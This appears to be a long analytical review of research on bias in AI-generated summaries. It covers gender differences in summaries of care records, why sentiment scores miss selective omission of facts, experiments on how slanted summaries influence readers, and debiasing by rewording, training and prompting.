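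If Gemma's summaries are unfair to women because they leave out women's needs, then a summary that leaves out a man's needs is unfair to him. In one pair, BART opened both summaries with the same description of dementia, limited sight and a history of falls. It then described the man's new friends and love of singing, but the woman's need for help with all her basic care and her risk of wandering. The man's summary is more cheerful but less useful to a care manager.

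Rickman did not observe either kind of harm. No social worker used these summaries to make a decision, and nobody measured how many hours of care followed or asked the people described what they thought of the wording.

### Weak points in the design

Llama 3 prepared the texts that it later summarised, which may have given it an advantage, since a model might summarise text in its own style more consistently. The preparation could also have introduced differences between the versions. Each swapped version went through Llama 3 one more time than its original, and more of the men's versions were swapped because more of the originals were about women.

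This is unlikely to explain Gemma's results. Rickman reports that the two sets of inputs used the listed theme words equally often, and the two scorers found no significant gap between the sets. All four models also received the same texts, so a hidden slant in the inputs should have appeared in Llama 3's summaries too. The advantage to Llama 3 is harder to dismiss. To rule it out, a different model or a person would have to prepare the texts.

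The statistical evidence is weaker for the themes than for sentiment. Rickman's test on the theme totals treats every word as independent, but a summary that mentions dementia once may well repeat it, and each version of a portrait produced six summaries per model. If this clustering doubled the random variation, the physical health gap would barely reach the usual significance threshold, and the mental health gap would miss it. The pairing could have the opposite effect, because two summaries of the same portrait share much of their content and may differ less than the test assumes. Resampling whole records, as Rickman did for sentiment, would settle this. Until someone does that, Llama 3 offers a rough comparison. Its physical health gap on the same portraits was 78 words, compared with Gemma's 674.

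Clustering is a more serious problem for rare words. T5 used "gardening" 25 times for men and never for women, and BART used "land" 18 times for women and never for men. A few portraits, each summarised several times, could easily produce such counts. In Rickman's appendices, BART's average scores with a 300-token limit and with no limit match to seven decimal places. BART probably produced identical text under both settings, in which case the tests counted every word twice.

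The count for "disabled" needs the same caution. LSE puts it first among the terms that appeared significantly more often for men, but Gemma used it only 19 times in 7,404 summaries. The difference for "unable" is less dramatic but is based on far more cases.

Rickman also did not measure how much two summaries of the same version differ under the same settings, though a second set of data gives some reassurance. Because the real records were confidential, Rickman had language models write roughly 400 artificial case notes and repeated the analysis on them. Gemma again mentioned physical and mental health significantly more for men and used "text" and "describe" more for women, and Llama 3 again showed no significant gap. The exception was "assistance", the supposedly softer word, which was more common for men.

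The portraits were also much shorter than the records that such software is meant to summarize, which can span decades. A model has to leave out more when a record is longer, so the gap could be larger for longer records, but Rickman sees no compelling reason to expect length alone to change the gendered wording.

### From one model to the tools in use

Rickman's results do not show that the software used by English councils is biased. According to LSE, over half of England's local authorities use large language models to support social workers, but it is unclear which models. The Guardian's *AI tools used by English councils downplay women’s health issues, study finds* (2025) claimed that the tools in use at more than half of councils were downplaying women's health, even though it quotes Rickman as saying that "we don't actually know which models are being used". Both LSE and The Guardian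 report 29,616 pairs of summaries, double the real figure.

Google replied that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma and that it expected the third, already available in August 2025, to do better. The Guardian also reported that Google had never recommended the model for medical purposes. Google's expectation is reasonable, but there appears to be no published repeat of the care-record test on newer models. Size alone may not help, since Subbiah and colleagues suspect that larger models may bring a more biased perspective to summaries, though they compared only small ones. Llama 3's good result may not carry over to other material, because Rickman cites research that found more gender bias in its summaries of Wikipedia content.

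Rickman reports that BART's summaries used "emotional" more often for women, and "anxious" 30 times for men and once for women. Cho (2026), in *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, describes the findings incorrectly. Cho presents Rickman's study as the clearest demonstration of bias in an algorithm and says that Gemma kept objective language about men's cognitive decline and fracture risk but recast the same facts about women as emotional sensitivity and anxiety, which Rickman does not report.

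The nearest test on other models is Huijzer and Chen's study of short requests, in which the applicant's gender made no significant difference to decisions based on the summaries. That is little evidence about care records, but it would be useful to extend Rickman's method by having a model make a decision from each summary, to test whether the missing details affect the decision.

Most newer medical audits don't examine summaries. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews earlier work on diagnosis, treatment plans, predicted costs and emergency triage. In one study it describes, Hanna and colleagues did examine generated text. They gave ChatGPT 100 records of patients with HIV, each in four versions that differed only in race or ethnicity, and compared the outputs on sentiment, subjectivity and reading ease. These measures don't show which facts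 the text includes.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a gender-swap audit of emergency triage, used two controls that a repeat of Rickman's study could borrow. It ran identical prompts several times to measure how much the answers varied, and it added a version of each case with the name and gender removed but the age kept. If Gemma mentioned as many illnesses in its summaries of gender-neutral records as in its summaries of men's, it was leaving things out for women, whereas if the gender-neutral summaries resembled those of women, it was adding emphasis for men.

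## Why a sentiment score can miss selective framing

Gemma's care summaries for women had more positive sentiment scores but mentioned fewer of the women's health problems. Sentiment scores can also mislead about other models, for several reasons.

### A missing fact has no score

If a summary leaves out a fall, a sentiment scorer has nothing to rate in its place.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, found a case of selective framing in explanations of automated decisions. Using public datasets, they simulated decisions to refuse people a loan, a promotion or a place at law school, or to send pupils to remedial classes. Five language models then explained each decision in plain English. The prompt listed the three facts that had mattered most to the decision and the rest of the person's profile.

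Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured 38% of rejected non-white law applicants that their race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% of rejected white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the 38% fell to 10%. The assurance used some of the 250 words allowed for each explanation. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the less important facts when the prompt stated race and gender, and 28.0% when it didn't. With three such facts per applicant, that is 22 mentions instead of 42 across 50 explanations. The reduction was small for any one applicant, but it fell mainly on non-white applicants. A count of positive and negative words showed no significant gap in tone among the law applicants. All six tone gaps in the study involved pupils or people applying for credit.

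More elaborate tools have the same difficulty. *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a news-bias detector in which three language-model agents examine a text and debate whether it is biased. An agent's claim of bias counts only if the agent quotes a supporting passage and software confirms that the passage is in the text. This sensibly guards against invented evidence, but an agent cannot quote a missing fact, just as BASIL's annotators could not mark one. The detector can therefore notice an omission only if the remaining text looks one-sided. Its score of 83.4 out of 100 comes from a benchmark of single sentences, so it does not measure whether the detector can notice what an article left out.

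### Neutral facts can add up to a stereotype

Most facts about a person's job, income or religion are neither pleasant nor unpleasant to read, yet together they make up much of a portrait. *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* shows how much they can vary while tone stays level. GPT-4o mini invented 50 profiles for each ethnic group named in the prompt:

| Group | Median sentiment | Lower-class | Upper-class | Most common job |
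|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.08 | 0% | 6% | Software engineer (30%) |
| Black | 0.14 | 14% | 0% | Community organizer (64%) |
| Hispanic | 0.11 | 38% | 0% | Community organizer (48%) |
| Asian | 0.11 | 0% | 12% | Software engineer (92%) |

The Hispanic and Asian profiles have the same median sentiment, but the model made more than a third of the Hispanic people, and none of the Asian people, lower-class. The profiles of white people have the lowest sentiment, although none of those people are lower-class either. An audit of tone alone would show a slight disadvantage for white people and miss the differences in class and work.

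Whether these differences are unfair depends on the baseline. If the model should treat all groups equally, it portrayed Hispanic people as too poor. But its 38% for Hispanic people was about right compared with the study's real-world figures, and by that baseline the error was that it invented no poor white or Asian people. The sentiment scores don't show either problem.

### Bad news lowers the score

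A sentiment scorer cannot easily distinguish an unkind description from a kind description of something bad. "Infection" and "fracture" lower a score however considerately the writer mentions them, but in a care summary these words are the reason someone gets a visit.

The subject of a text can affect its score more than the writer's attitude does. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' study, explanations to credit applicants averaged 0.16 on a scale from −1 to +1, while explanations to employees refused a promotion averaged 0.49, even though the employees had the higher predicted risk. The difference seems to come from vocabulary. A typical credit explanation used "risk" 2.4 times as part of the phrase "bad credit risk", while the explanations to employees often used "commitment" and "stability", which count as positive. The researchers avoided this problem by comparing groups only within a dataset,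 but a study that compares texts about different occupations can't avoid it that way. If a model wrote about nurses and florists with equal respect, its texts about nurses would probably still score lower because nursing involves illness.

Joshi and colleagues partly address the problem by giving their detector a list of 234 terms, including medical and legal ones, that it must not treat as loaded language. A similar list in a sentiment scorer would stop "fracture" from lowering a summary's score. But the score would then be the same whether or not the summary mentioned the fracture.

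### Averages cancel

Suppose a care record contains four facts, and a scorer gives each one a value:

- The person has a fracture (−0.6).
- The person refuses care (−0.6).
- The person enjoys gardening (+0.4).
- The person lives alone (−0.1).

The numbers are invented, and a summary has room for two facts. Its score is the average of the two.

| The summary mentions | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
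| Fracture, gardening | (−0.6 + 0.4) / 2 | −0.10 |
| Refuses care, gardening | (−0.6 + 0.4) / 2 | −0.10 |
| Fracture, lives alone | (−0.6 − 0.1) / 2 | −0.35 |
| Gardening, lives alone | (0.4 − 0.1) / 2 | +0.15 |

The top two summaries have the same score, but the first portrays an injured gardener who needs help and the second portrays a gardener who refuses it. A manager might send a carer to the first and close the second's case. If a model wrote the first summary for every man and the second for every woman, every summary would score −0.10. The difference in means would be zero, and so would the Wasserstein distance, which showed the difference between the Hales' summaries. No statistic calculated from these scores could detect the difference in portrayal.

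The bottom two summaries differ by half a point, and the one that hides the injury looks kinder.

Real stereotypes often combine good and bad traits, which can cancel out in a sentiment score. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026), six models rated people from 34 regions on warmth and competence. The warmer a model rated people from a region, the less competent it tended to rate them. The correlations ran from −0.16 for GPT-5.4 to −0.56 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and all except GPT-5.4's were statistically significant. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 19 models generally rated people with minority-associated names higher on hireability but lower on self-discipline than people with white-associated names. A single favourability score would average out much of either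 pattern. Both studies used ratings, though, so they don't show how often such mixtures appear in the models' prose.

### Praise can stereotype

Flattering descriptions can be as stereotyped as insulting ones. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe imaginary people, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The prompts covered five ethnic groups and three genders. Each model wrote 90 descriptions for each of the 15 combinations, 2,700 in total.

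Cheng and colleagues then looked for words that set each group apart. They took the idea from linguistics, where a "marked" category is one that people name explicitly and an unmarked one is the default that they leave unsaid. American texts, for example, mention race less often when a person is white. The method treats white people and men as the defaults and works as follows:

1. Compare how often each word appears in descriptions of the group and of the default group.
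2. Express the difference as a log-odds ratio, using the word's frequency in the other descriptions to stop rare words from producing extreme values.
3. Keep the words whose ratio is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero.
4. For a combined group such as Black women, keep only the words that pass against both white people and men.

Nobody has to list the stereotypes in advance. The words for Asian women included "petite", "delicate" and "silky", those for Latina women included "vibrant" and "curvaceous", and those for Black women included "strength" and "resilience". In one of GPT-4's descriptions, a Black woman's eyes "sparkle with an unspoken strength and resilience". In another, a white man mentions that he sometimes burns in the sun.

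VADER rated the descriptions as very positive, with averages of 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5 out of 1. But the words that distinguished the groups averaged 0.05, and none scored below zero, so most must have scored at or near zero. The descriptions' scores therefore reflect their generally positive tone and almost nothing about how they differed between groups.

Praise for strength or resilience can still do harm. Cheng and colleagues cite research that links the ideal of the "Strong Black Woman" to psychological distress and poor health. In a care summary, "resilient" might also suggest that the person can manage without help.

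The published averages combine all the groups, so the study does not show that VADER scored every group equally. Some words will also pass the 1.96 threshold by chance when the vocabulary is large. But chance can't explain most of the pattern. A separate classifier identified the group behind a GPT-4 description about 96% of the time, even after the researchers removed pronouns and explicit mentions of race and gender.

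A model can be expected to mention ethnicity when the prompt does, so Cheng and colleagues compared the models with people who had answered the same kind of prompt about being Black or white. The models used more words from published lists of racial stereotypes than the people did, but only words that sounded favourable or neutral, such as "tall" and "athletic". Oddly, GPT-3.5 used more of the words stereotypically associated with Black people when describing white people than when describing Black people, which is a good reason not to rely on a fixed list.

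*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) repeats the analysis on newer models and finds similar patterns, including "resilience" for Black people and "heritage" for groups other than white people. These patterns are less common when the prompt indicates identity through a name or is written as an interview.

### Scoring content and tone separately

In *GPF-LIVENEWS*, Haque, Rahman and colleagues (2026) measured both content and tone in answers about current news. They gave 23 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI short items from the BBC and Reuters, each with a question from a reader who stated an identity, such as "Muslim", "veteran" or "rural American". Combining 42 identities with seven types of question gave 294 prompts per item for each model.

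They compared the answers given to different identities within a category, such as religion. For content, they turned each answer into a list of word frequencies in which rarer words count for more, a technique known as TF-IDF, and averaged the distance between every pair of answers:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - \cos(z_i, z_j)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers and $z_i$ is the word-frequency list for answer $i$. A value of 0 means that the answers use the same words in the same proportions, and 1 means that they share none. For tone, Haque and colleagues measured how widely the answers' VADER scores were spread. They also ran several controls:

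| Prompt | Spread in content | Spread in tone |
|---|---|---|
| Reader states an identity | 0.050 | 0.513 |
| Reader has a meaningless label, such as "Group A" | 0.023 | 0.501 |
| Reader states no identity | 0.018 | 0.496 |
| Same prompt repeated | 0.014 | 0.492 |

Stating an identity nearly tripled the spread in content but increased the spread in tone by only about 3%. Haque and colleagues conclude that models often change their emphasis and recommendations more than their emotional tone. The last row of the table weakens that conclusion, because repeating an identical prompt already produced a tone spread of 0.492, so about 96% of the main figure was ordinary variation between runs. A measure with that much noise could easily miss a real change in tone. The results are better evidence that VADER was poorly suited to this task, and anyone who monitored only its scores would have missed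 most of what changed.

The study also differs from most of those above because it varies the reader's identity, not the group that the text describes. A report on jobs matters differently to a student and a senior citizen, so different answers may both be good. The models also had instructions to explain how the news affected demographic groups, which encourages tailored answers. No human reviewers judged which differences were justified. Some look hard to defend, such as when one model's answer about an American football result mentioned the popularity of football in Hispanic communities.

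Word frequencies are also a crude guide to content. Two answers can look different because they give the same advice in different words, or because one repeats "veteran" and the other "student" in otherwise identical text. Haque and colleagues checked this by replacing word frequencies with a language model that compares meanings. The new scores correlated at 0.82 with the originals, and the broad pattern held.

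### Does selection always change tone?

One could object that the two biases can't really be separated, because a writer who selects different facts will usually change the tone as well. Mentioning a fracture in a summary makes it gloomier, however it is worded. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) even defines a change of framing as a change in sentiment between a source and its summary.

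Van den Bulck and colleagues have evidence that supports the objection. When they labelled pupils' health as bad, GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 44% of its explanations, up from 2%, although the prompt said that health had played no part in the decision. The average sentiment fell from 0.44 to 0.38, largely because the subject changed rather than because the tone towards pupils in poor health became harsher. Almost all of this fall was in explanations that mentioned health, where sentiment dropped from 0.50 to 0.39, compared with a drop from 0.40 to 0.38 in the others.

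The objection is right that sentiment scores mix the effects of wording and selection, but the two biases are still different. A writer can replace "wants to stay in her flat" with "stubborn" and leave the rest of the summary alone, or can omit the fracture and mention the refusal of care instead, and get the same score either way. Rewording corrects the first summary, but the second needs the missing fact.

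Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Positivity Bias in AI-Generated Summaries of User-Generated Content*, studied where a summary's tone comes from. The Chinese social media platform Weibo uses AI to summarise posts under trending hashtags. The system picks a small sample of posts, then summarises them. Liu and Zhang collected 2,421 summaries from hashtags that trended in November 2024, the 22,172 sampled posts behind them, and 644,485 posts from the hashtags overall. They scored everything with a classifier whose scale runs from about −2 to +2.

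| Text | Average sentiment |
|---|---|
| All posts | 0.39 |
| Sampled posts | 0.45 |
| AI summaries | 1.04 |

The summaries were 0.65 more positive than the public discussion. Sampling accounts for 0.06 of this and writing for the other 0.59.

The evidence for the sampling step is weaker than it looks. Liu and Zhang report a significant difference between the sampled posts and all posts for 1,939 of the hashtags, but their test treats the sample's median score as exact. A typical sample had only nine posts, so even a random sample would often show a significant difference. They also observed that the system tended to choose posts from influential users and verified institutions. This is a more direct sign of selection, but they did not measure it.

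The shift at the writing step is large and consistent, but it does not measure wording alone. The model has to choose facts and opinions as well as phrases when it turns nine posts into one summary, so the 0.59 combines bias in selection and wording. Some of it may also come from the scorer, which might rate polished prose as more positive than casual posts. Human-written summaries of the same posts would help to settle that. The study also does not compare social groups, so it shows how positivity can enter a summary but not which groups it favours.

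Liu and Zhang then tested whether the summaries affected what people posted later. Because Weibo had added summaries to only some hashtags, the researchers could compare the change in sentiment under hashtags with and without one. They found no significant effect. For hashtags with positive summaries, the estimate was −0.041 with a standard error of 0.041, so a rise of more than about 0.04 is unlikely. But users had to scroll down to a folded summary and click on it to read it in full, so many people probably never did. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a summary affects someone who reads it, and the test didn't measure whether readers came away with a false idea of public opinion.

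### When a sentiment gap is a useful alarm

A sentiment gap is worth investigating if it comes from matched pairs, it is larger than the differences between repeated runs, and the scorer shows no comparable gap on the inputs. In that case, changing the group named has almost certainly changed the output. But the gap alone doesn't show whether the wording or the facts changed, or which group is worse off, so someone still has to read the summaries and count what they mention.

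Comparing each summary's score with the source's score can also help. The four facts in the invented care record average −0.225. The summary that mentions only gardening and living alone scores 0.375 higher, which is a reason to check whether it leaves out bad news. But this check does not distinguish the summary describing an injured gardener from the one describing a gardener who refuses care, because both score 0.125 above the record's average.

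If a sensitive test finds no gap, that is fair evidence that the model is not openly harsher about one group, but it is no evidence that the model selects facts evenly. A council that finds equal sentiment scores for men and women would still have to check whether both sets of summaries mention the falls.

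## What readers notice and how they are influenced

The harm a slanted summary does depends partly on whether readers notice the slant and try to allow for it. Readers who miss it may take the summary as the whole story. Loaded words are presumably easier to notice than missing facts, because they are visible on the page. The experimental evidence on this is thin, and the main studies concern news, shopping and health rather than social groups.

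### Whether readers notice

Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, varied tone and selection in the same experiment. They had GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 rewrite a news article about American emergency managers who were no longer counting on help from the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The rewrites had either a neutral or an extreme tone, and either balanced or one-sided framing. For the one-sided versions, they told the models to omit opposing views. The neutral one-sided version therefore resembles the calm summary of Mrs Hale's record, which sounds fair but leaves out the falls.

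Each of 180 Americans read one version of the article, 45 per version, without knowing that a model had rewritten it. Another 45 read the original. They rated from 1 to 7 how biased the article seemed, how trustworthy it was and how far its arguments favoured one side.

| Version | Bias | Trustworthiness | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.00 | 5.38 | 5.33 |
| Neutral, balanced | 4.80 | 5.27 | 5.27 |
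| Neutral, one-sided | 5.02 | 5.20 | 5.42 |
| Extreme, balanced | 5.36 | 5.44 | 5.53 |
| Extreme, one-sided | 5.16 | 5.42 | 5.38 |

The version people read made no significant difference to any of the three ratings. The paper's abstract says that extreme sentiment lowered trustworthiness, but its introduction says that sentiment changed little and that framing had more influence on perceived bias and imbalance. The table supports neither claim. Readers rated the extreme versions about 0.2 points more trustworthy than the neutral ones. Average ratings for bias and imbalance differed by about 0.01 points or less between the one-sided and balanced versions.

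If readers reacted to anything, it was tone, since the extreme versions scored 0.35 points higher for bias than the neutral ones. When Khatiwada and colleagues combined these ratings with a second set, collected after they revealed the rewriting, perceived bias differed among the versions (p = 0.046). But no single pair of versions differed significantly after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The closest pair was the extreme balanced and neutral balanced versions, at about p = 0.055. They connect the extreme balanced version's high bias rating to the hostile media effect, in which partisans see even balanced coverage as biased against their side, but a larger study would first have to show that the difference is real.

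Tone had a clearer effect on emotions, which participants rated from 1 to 5. Disgust averaged 2.62 for the original and 3.36 for both extreme versions. Anxiety rose from 2.84 for the original to 3.53 for the extreme one-sided version. These increases were significant, but rewriting alone may explain part of them, since even the neutral balanced version scored 3.07 for disgust. For both emotions, the only significant differences were between an extreme version and the original, not between extreme and neutral rewrites.

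It would be easy to conclude that readers cannot detect omissions, but this experiment was a weak test of that. The one-sided versions may not have been very one-sided. To check them, the researchers labelled each sentence as pro, neutral or con and calculated the entropy of the labels:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of sentences with label $i$. The score is higher when the sentences are spread more evenly among the labels. An article with no sentences on one side can score at most 1, but the one-sided versions scored 1.30 and 1.22, not far below the balanced versions' 1.40 and 1.37. Unless the labels were wrong, both sides still appeared in every version. Three expert reviewers also gave this article's rewrites a lower average rating for clarity of framing than the rewrites of the two articles the researchers rejected. However, they thought its one-sided neutral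 version did what the prompt asked.

The participants' answers raise doubts too. They rated the original as both fairly biased and fairly trustworthy, and after reading about looming disasters they reported more happiness (3.47) than anxiety (2.84). Khatiwada and colleagues discarded 115 of the 225 sets of written answers because they included copied passages, AI-generated replies and hotel reviews. Everyone had passed an attention check, but some people may have read the article too carelessly to notice any bias. With 45 readers per version, the study could also easily have missed a small effect.

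The second stage gave readers a better chance to spot omissions. Khatiwada and colleagues told participants that a model had modified their article, showed them the original and asked how the two differed. Their average answer on whether the modified version left out important information was 4.67 out of 7. Across five questions about distortion, readers of the neutral one-sided version reported the least distortion (4.35) and readers of the neutral balanced version the most (4.64), but the differences between versions were not significant. So even with the original to compare, readers did not single out the neutral one-sided version. This is consistent with omissions being hard to notice in neutrally worded text, but careless reading would produce the same result.

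Trust fell by about a quarter of a point at this stage, although, according to the abstract, disclosure modestly improved it. Participants learned about the model and saw the original at the same time, so either could have caused the drop.

Many participants would accept a change of tone if they knew about it. The survey described an AI summary that would make distressing news less upsetting without altering the facts. About 29% said they would be comfortable relying on it, another 34% would be if it were clearly labeled, and 25% wanted human oversight. These answers don't show whether participants would accept a summary that left out the distressing facts.

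### Summaries that change a purchase

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* looks at decisions rather than impressions. Six language models summarised Amazon reviews of electronics and interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. On average, the summaries changed the source's sentiment in 26.42% of cases and gave too much weight to its beginning in 10.12%.

The study uses "framing bias" to mean a change in sentiment between source and summary, which differs from selective framing. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative, and any change of label counted as framing bias. The other measure, "primacy bias", is closer to selective framing. The researchers split each source into thirds and scored how similar in meaning the summary was to each third. They counted a summary as biased if its score for the opening third exceeded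 its score for the middle third by more than 0.05.

A summary can get a different label from its source because it changes the wording or because it changes which facts are included. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, an earlier version of the same study, give the example of a tablet review. The customer loved the apps and wallpapers and called the tablet light and attractive, but complained about the storage and battery and decided to return it. GPT-3.5's summary mentioned the apps and customisation, dropped most of the other praise and kept the main complaints. The label changed from neutral to negative, although the summary's wording was no harsher than the customer's.

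It is debatable whether that summary is biased, since the customer was in fact returning the tablet. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* even takes the opposite view, that the summary plays down the customer's disappointment. An anonymous peer reviewer of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* objected that emphasising some parts of a text can be reasonable editorial judgement. The researchers replied that in an interview "all parts are equally valid". The academic overseeing the reviews was not persuaded, and answered that if this were so, summaries would have no point.

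Some of the changes are probably labelling errors. GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed with customers' star ratings for 92% of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and 8% of summaries independently, about 15% of pairs would appear to change even if every summary were faithful. Three of the four models in the earlier version had change rates between 14.5% and 16% on Amazon reviews. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because a review and its summary share much of their content, so the share of pairs that falsely appear to change is probably below 15%.

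The added models did worse. Qwen3-4B changed the sentiment of 45.9% of the interviews and Gemma 3 27B changed 41.9%, compared with 22% to 26% for the original four models. Including the added models raised the overall averages from 21.86% to 26.42% for sentiment and from 5.94% to 10.12% for primacy.

In the purchase experiment, 70 people read either original reviews or model-written summaries and decided whether to buy the products. They chose to buy 83.7% of the time after reading summaries and 52.3% after reading the originals, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. The paper's abstract says summary readers were "32% more likely" to buy, but 32 is the difference in percentage points between the rounded figures. The relative increase is 60%. Summary readers were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

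These figures come only from summaries that had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive, and according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers picked extreme cases. The figures therefore do not show how an ordinary AI summary affects shoppers. In the results that Alessa and colleagues published first, each of the four models turned a neutral or negative Amazon review positive only about 4% of the time, and more often made positive reviews neutral. The experiment is good evidence that a badly distorted summary can change a decision, at least a hypothetical one about buying a product such as a kettle or a headlamp.

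It is less clear whether the shoppers were responding to the summaries' tone or to what they left out. ScienceBlog describes a summary that praised a headlamp as bright and versatile but omitted complaints about its stiff headband and awkward charging port. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need one summary that included the complaints but used cheerful language, and another that omitted them but used plain language.

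### Which facts a summary stresses

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that emphasis influences readers. The researchers showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health topics. The pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, one stressing harms, or no summary. Stressing benefits or harms in this way is close to what Druckman calls emphasis framing.

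People's attitudes moved towards whichever side the summary stressed. Compared with people who saw no summary, the shift was 0.25 standard deviations for benefits and 0.27 for harms, which left the two groups about half a standard deviation apart. Summaries stressing harms also reduced people's intentions to act and their support for related policies, by just over 0.2 standard deviations each. Summaries stressing benefits had no significant effect on either, a result the paper's abstract does not mention. But the two kinds of summary did not differ significantly in strength, so this is only weak evidence that harms are more persuasive.

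Summaries stressing harms shifted attitudes more when they appeared at the top of the page than in the middle, but placement made no significant difference for summaries stressing benefits. Summaries stressing benefits influenced people more if they knew little about the topic or generally trusted AI. A manager who has never met the person in a care summary is in a similar position to readers who know little about the topic, though knowing little about a health topic differs from knowing little about a case.

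The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of selection. A summary about harms is likely to sound gloomier than one about benefits, so tone probably varied along with content. Some of the shift may also have been ordinary learning, since the comparison group had no summary to learn from. A summary can only influence people who read it, and many of the Weibo users in Liu and Zhang's study may not have done so.

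### Judging people from a summary

None of these three experiments had participants judge a person. Abeer Alessa, the lead researcher on the purchase study, told Live Science that similar shifts could affect how people are perceived when models summarise medical documents or students' profiles for school admissions. That seems likely, but the experiment did not test it.

The general finding that emphasis can influence readers probably carries over. Someone who has only a summary must judge from what it contains, whether it describes a headlamp or an 84-year-old woman. The size of the effect is much less certain. A social worker has professional training, a duty to the person and often access to the full record, which should all reduce the influence of a bad summary. A heavy caseload could increase that influence by leaving no time to check. Readers also bring their own assumptions about groups.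 If a manager already expects older women to cope well at home, a summary that omits Mrs Hale's falls might seem complete.

Bias about a group is even harder to notice. A manager might find "frail and stubborn" unkind, but cannot tell from one summary whether the model would have written the same about Mr Hale.

A direct test would give care managers one of three summaries of Mrs Hale's record: the neutral one, the one with loaded words or the calm one without the falls. Each manager would decide how urgently Mrs Hale needs a visit, and then say whether the summary seemed biased or incomplete. If those who read the calm version judged it fair but gave her a lower priority, the omission would have influenced them without their noticing. Repeating the test with "Mr Hale" would show whether the managers' assumptions about men and women strengthened or weakened the effect. Huijzer and Chen's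 study had a similar design, but a language model made the decisions.

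## Reducing each bias

An editor could turn the loaded summary of Mrs Hale's record back into the neutral one by changing a few words. Rewording would not fix the calm summary, which contains no loaded words but leaves out the falls.

Some debiasing tools work only on wording. *AutoJourn* (2026), a system for checking machine-written news, has a "Neutralise Bias" button that rewrites sentences flagged by a detector. Rewriting cut the detector's estimated probability of bias by 82% to 92%. The tool also scores higher when it changes little else, so a rewrite could score perfectly and still leave a one-sided article one-sided. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tests changes to wording and framing separately. In one experiment, a model could only replace charged words with milder ones and had to keep the facts and viewpoint. In the other, it could reframe the item for its audience.

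### Training for an even tone

Huang and colleagues measured sentiment bias by the distance between two groups' scores, and also tried to remove it through training. They worked with the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it predicts the next word. If two openings produce similar hidden states, the model should continue them in similar ways. Penalising the distance between scores directly would have taken too much computing time, because the model would have had to generate many sentences about designers and accountants at every training step.

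They trained an ordinary language model, then a small sentiment classifier that reads its hidden states. Finally, they continued training the language model on passages containing one of the listed words, such as "accountant", and compared each passage with a copy that named another occupation. The model had to minimise this quantity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\, d\big(f(h(x)),\, f(h(\tilde{x}))\big)$$

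The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual penalty for predicting the next word badly. The input $x$ is the text up to the group word, and $\tilde{x}$ is the altered copy. The function $h$ gives the hidden states, $f$ is the sentiment classifier, and $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on keeping sentiment even. A cruder version leaves out $f$ and penalizes differences between the hidden states directly, which makes the model treat the two occupations more alike in every respect.

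The sentiment version reduced bias, at least in tone. In people's ratings, the distance between texts about designers and accountants fell from 0.333 to 0.056, and the distance between texts about Libya and Iceland fell from 0.291 to 0.155.

The extra training also made the model's text less relevant to its openings. For occupations, the share of the news-trained model's continuations that were close in meaning to their opening fell from 17.9% before the training to 8.4% at the strongest sentiment setting, and the share that mentioned the occupation at all fell from 9.9% to 2.4%. Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, did not change, so checking it alone would have missed this loss. Sentiment evidently became more even partly because the model wrote less about the occupations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that ignored the group word altogether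 would be perfectly fair by their measure.

Later researchers have used preference training, in which a model learns from judgements about which of its outputs are better. *BiasGRPO* (2026) applies a recent form that compares several outputs with one another.

### Asking for balance

The simplest remedy for skewed selection is to add an instruction to the prompt, but the evidence that this works is poor. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* added "You must give equal attention to all speakers in your summary" and found no significant effect on the bias against people who spoke in the middle of a debate. With GPT-5, the instruction seems to have made summaries represent all speakers less accurately. On the study's fitted curve, the accuracy score for a middle speaker fell from 0.42 to 0.28.

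*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) tested an instruction telling two models not to prefer male authors when choosing references for a paper. The instruction reduced the bias only modestly, and not in every setting. When most of the candidate papers were by women, it strengthened the models' preference for the majority group.

The stated reader can affect which facts a model includes in a summary. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, presented at an EMNLP 2025 workshop, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had o1 and Llama 3.3 70B each write four summaries of each of 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions. In criminal cases, these were for a judge, a prosecutor, a defence attorney and a reader with no stated role. Other models then listed the facts in each decision and checked which ones each summary included. Summaries for attorneys generally included fewer facts than those for judges or for readers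 with no stated role.

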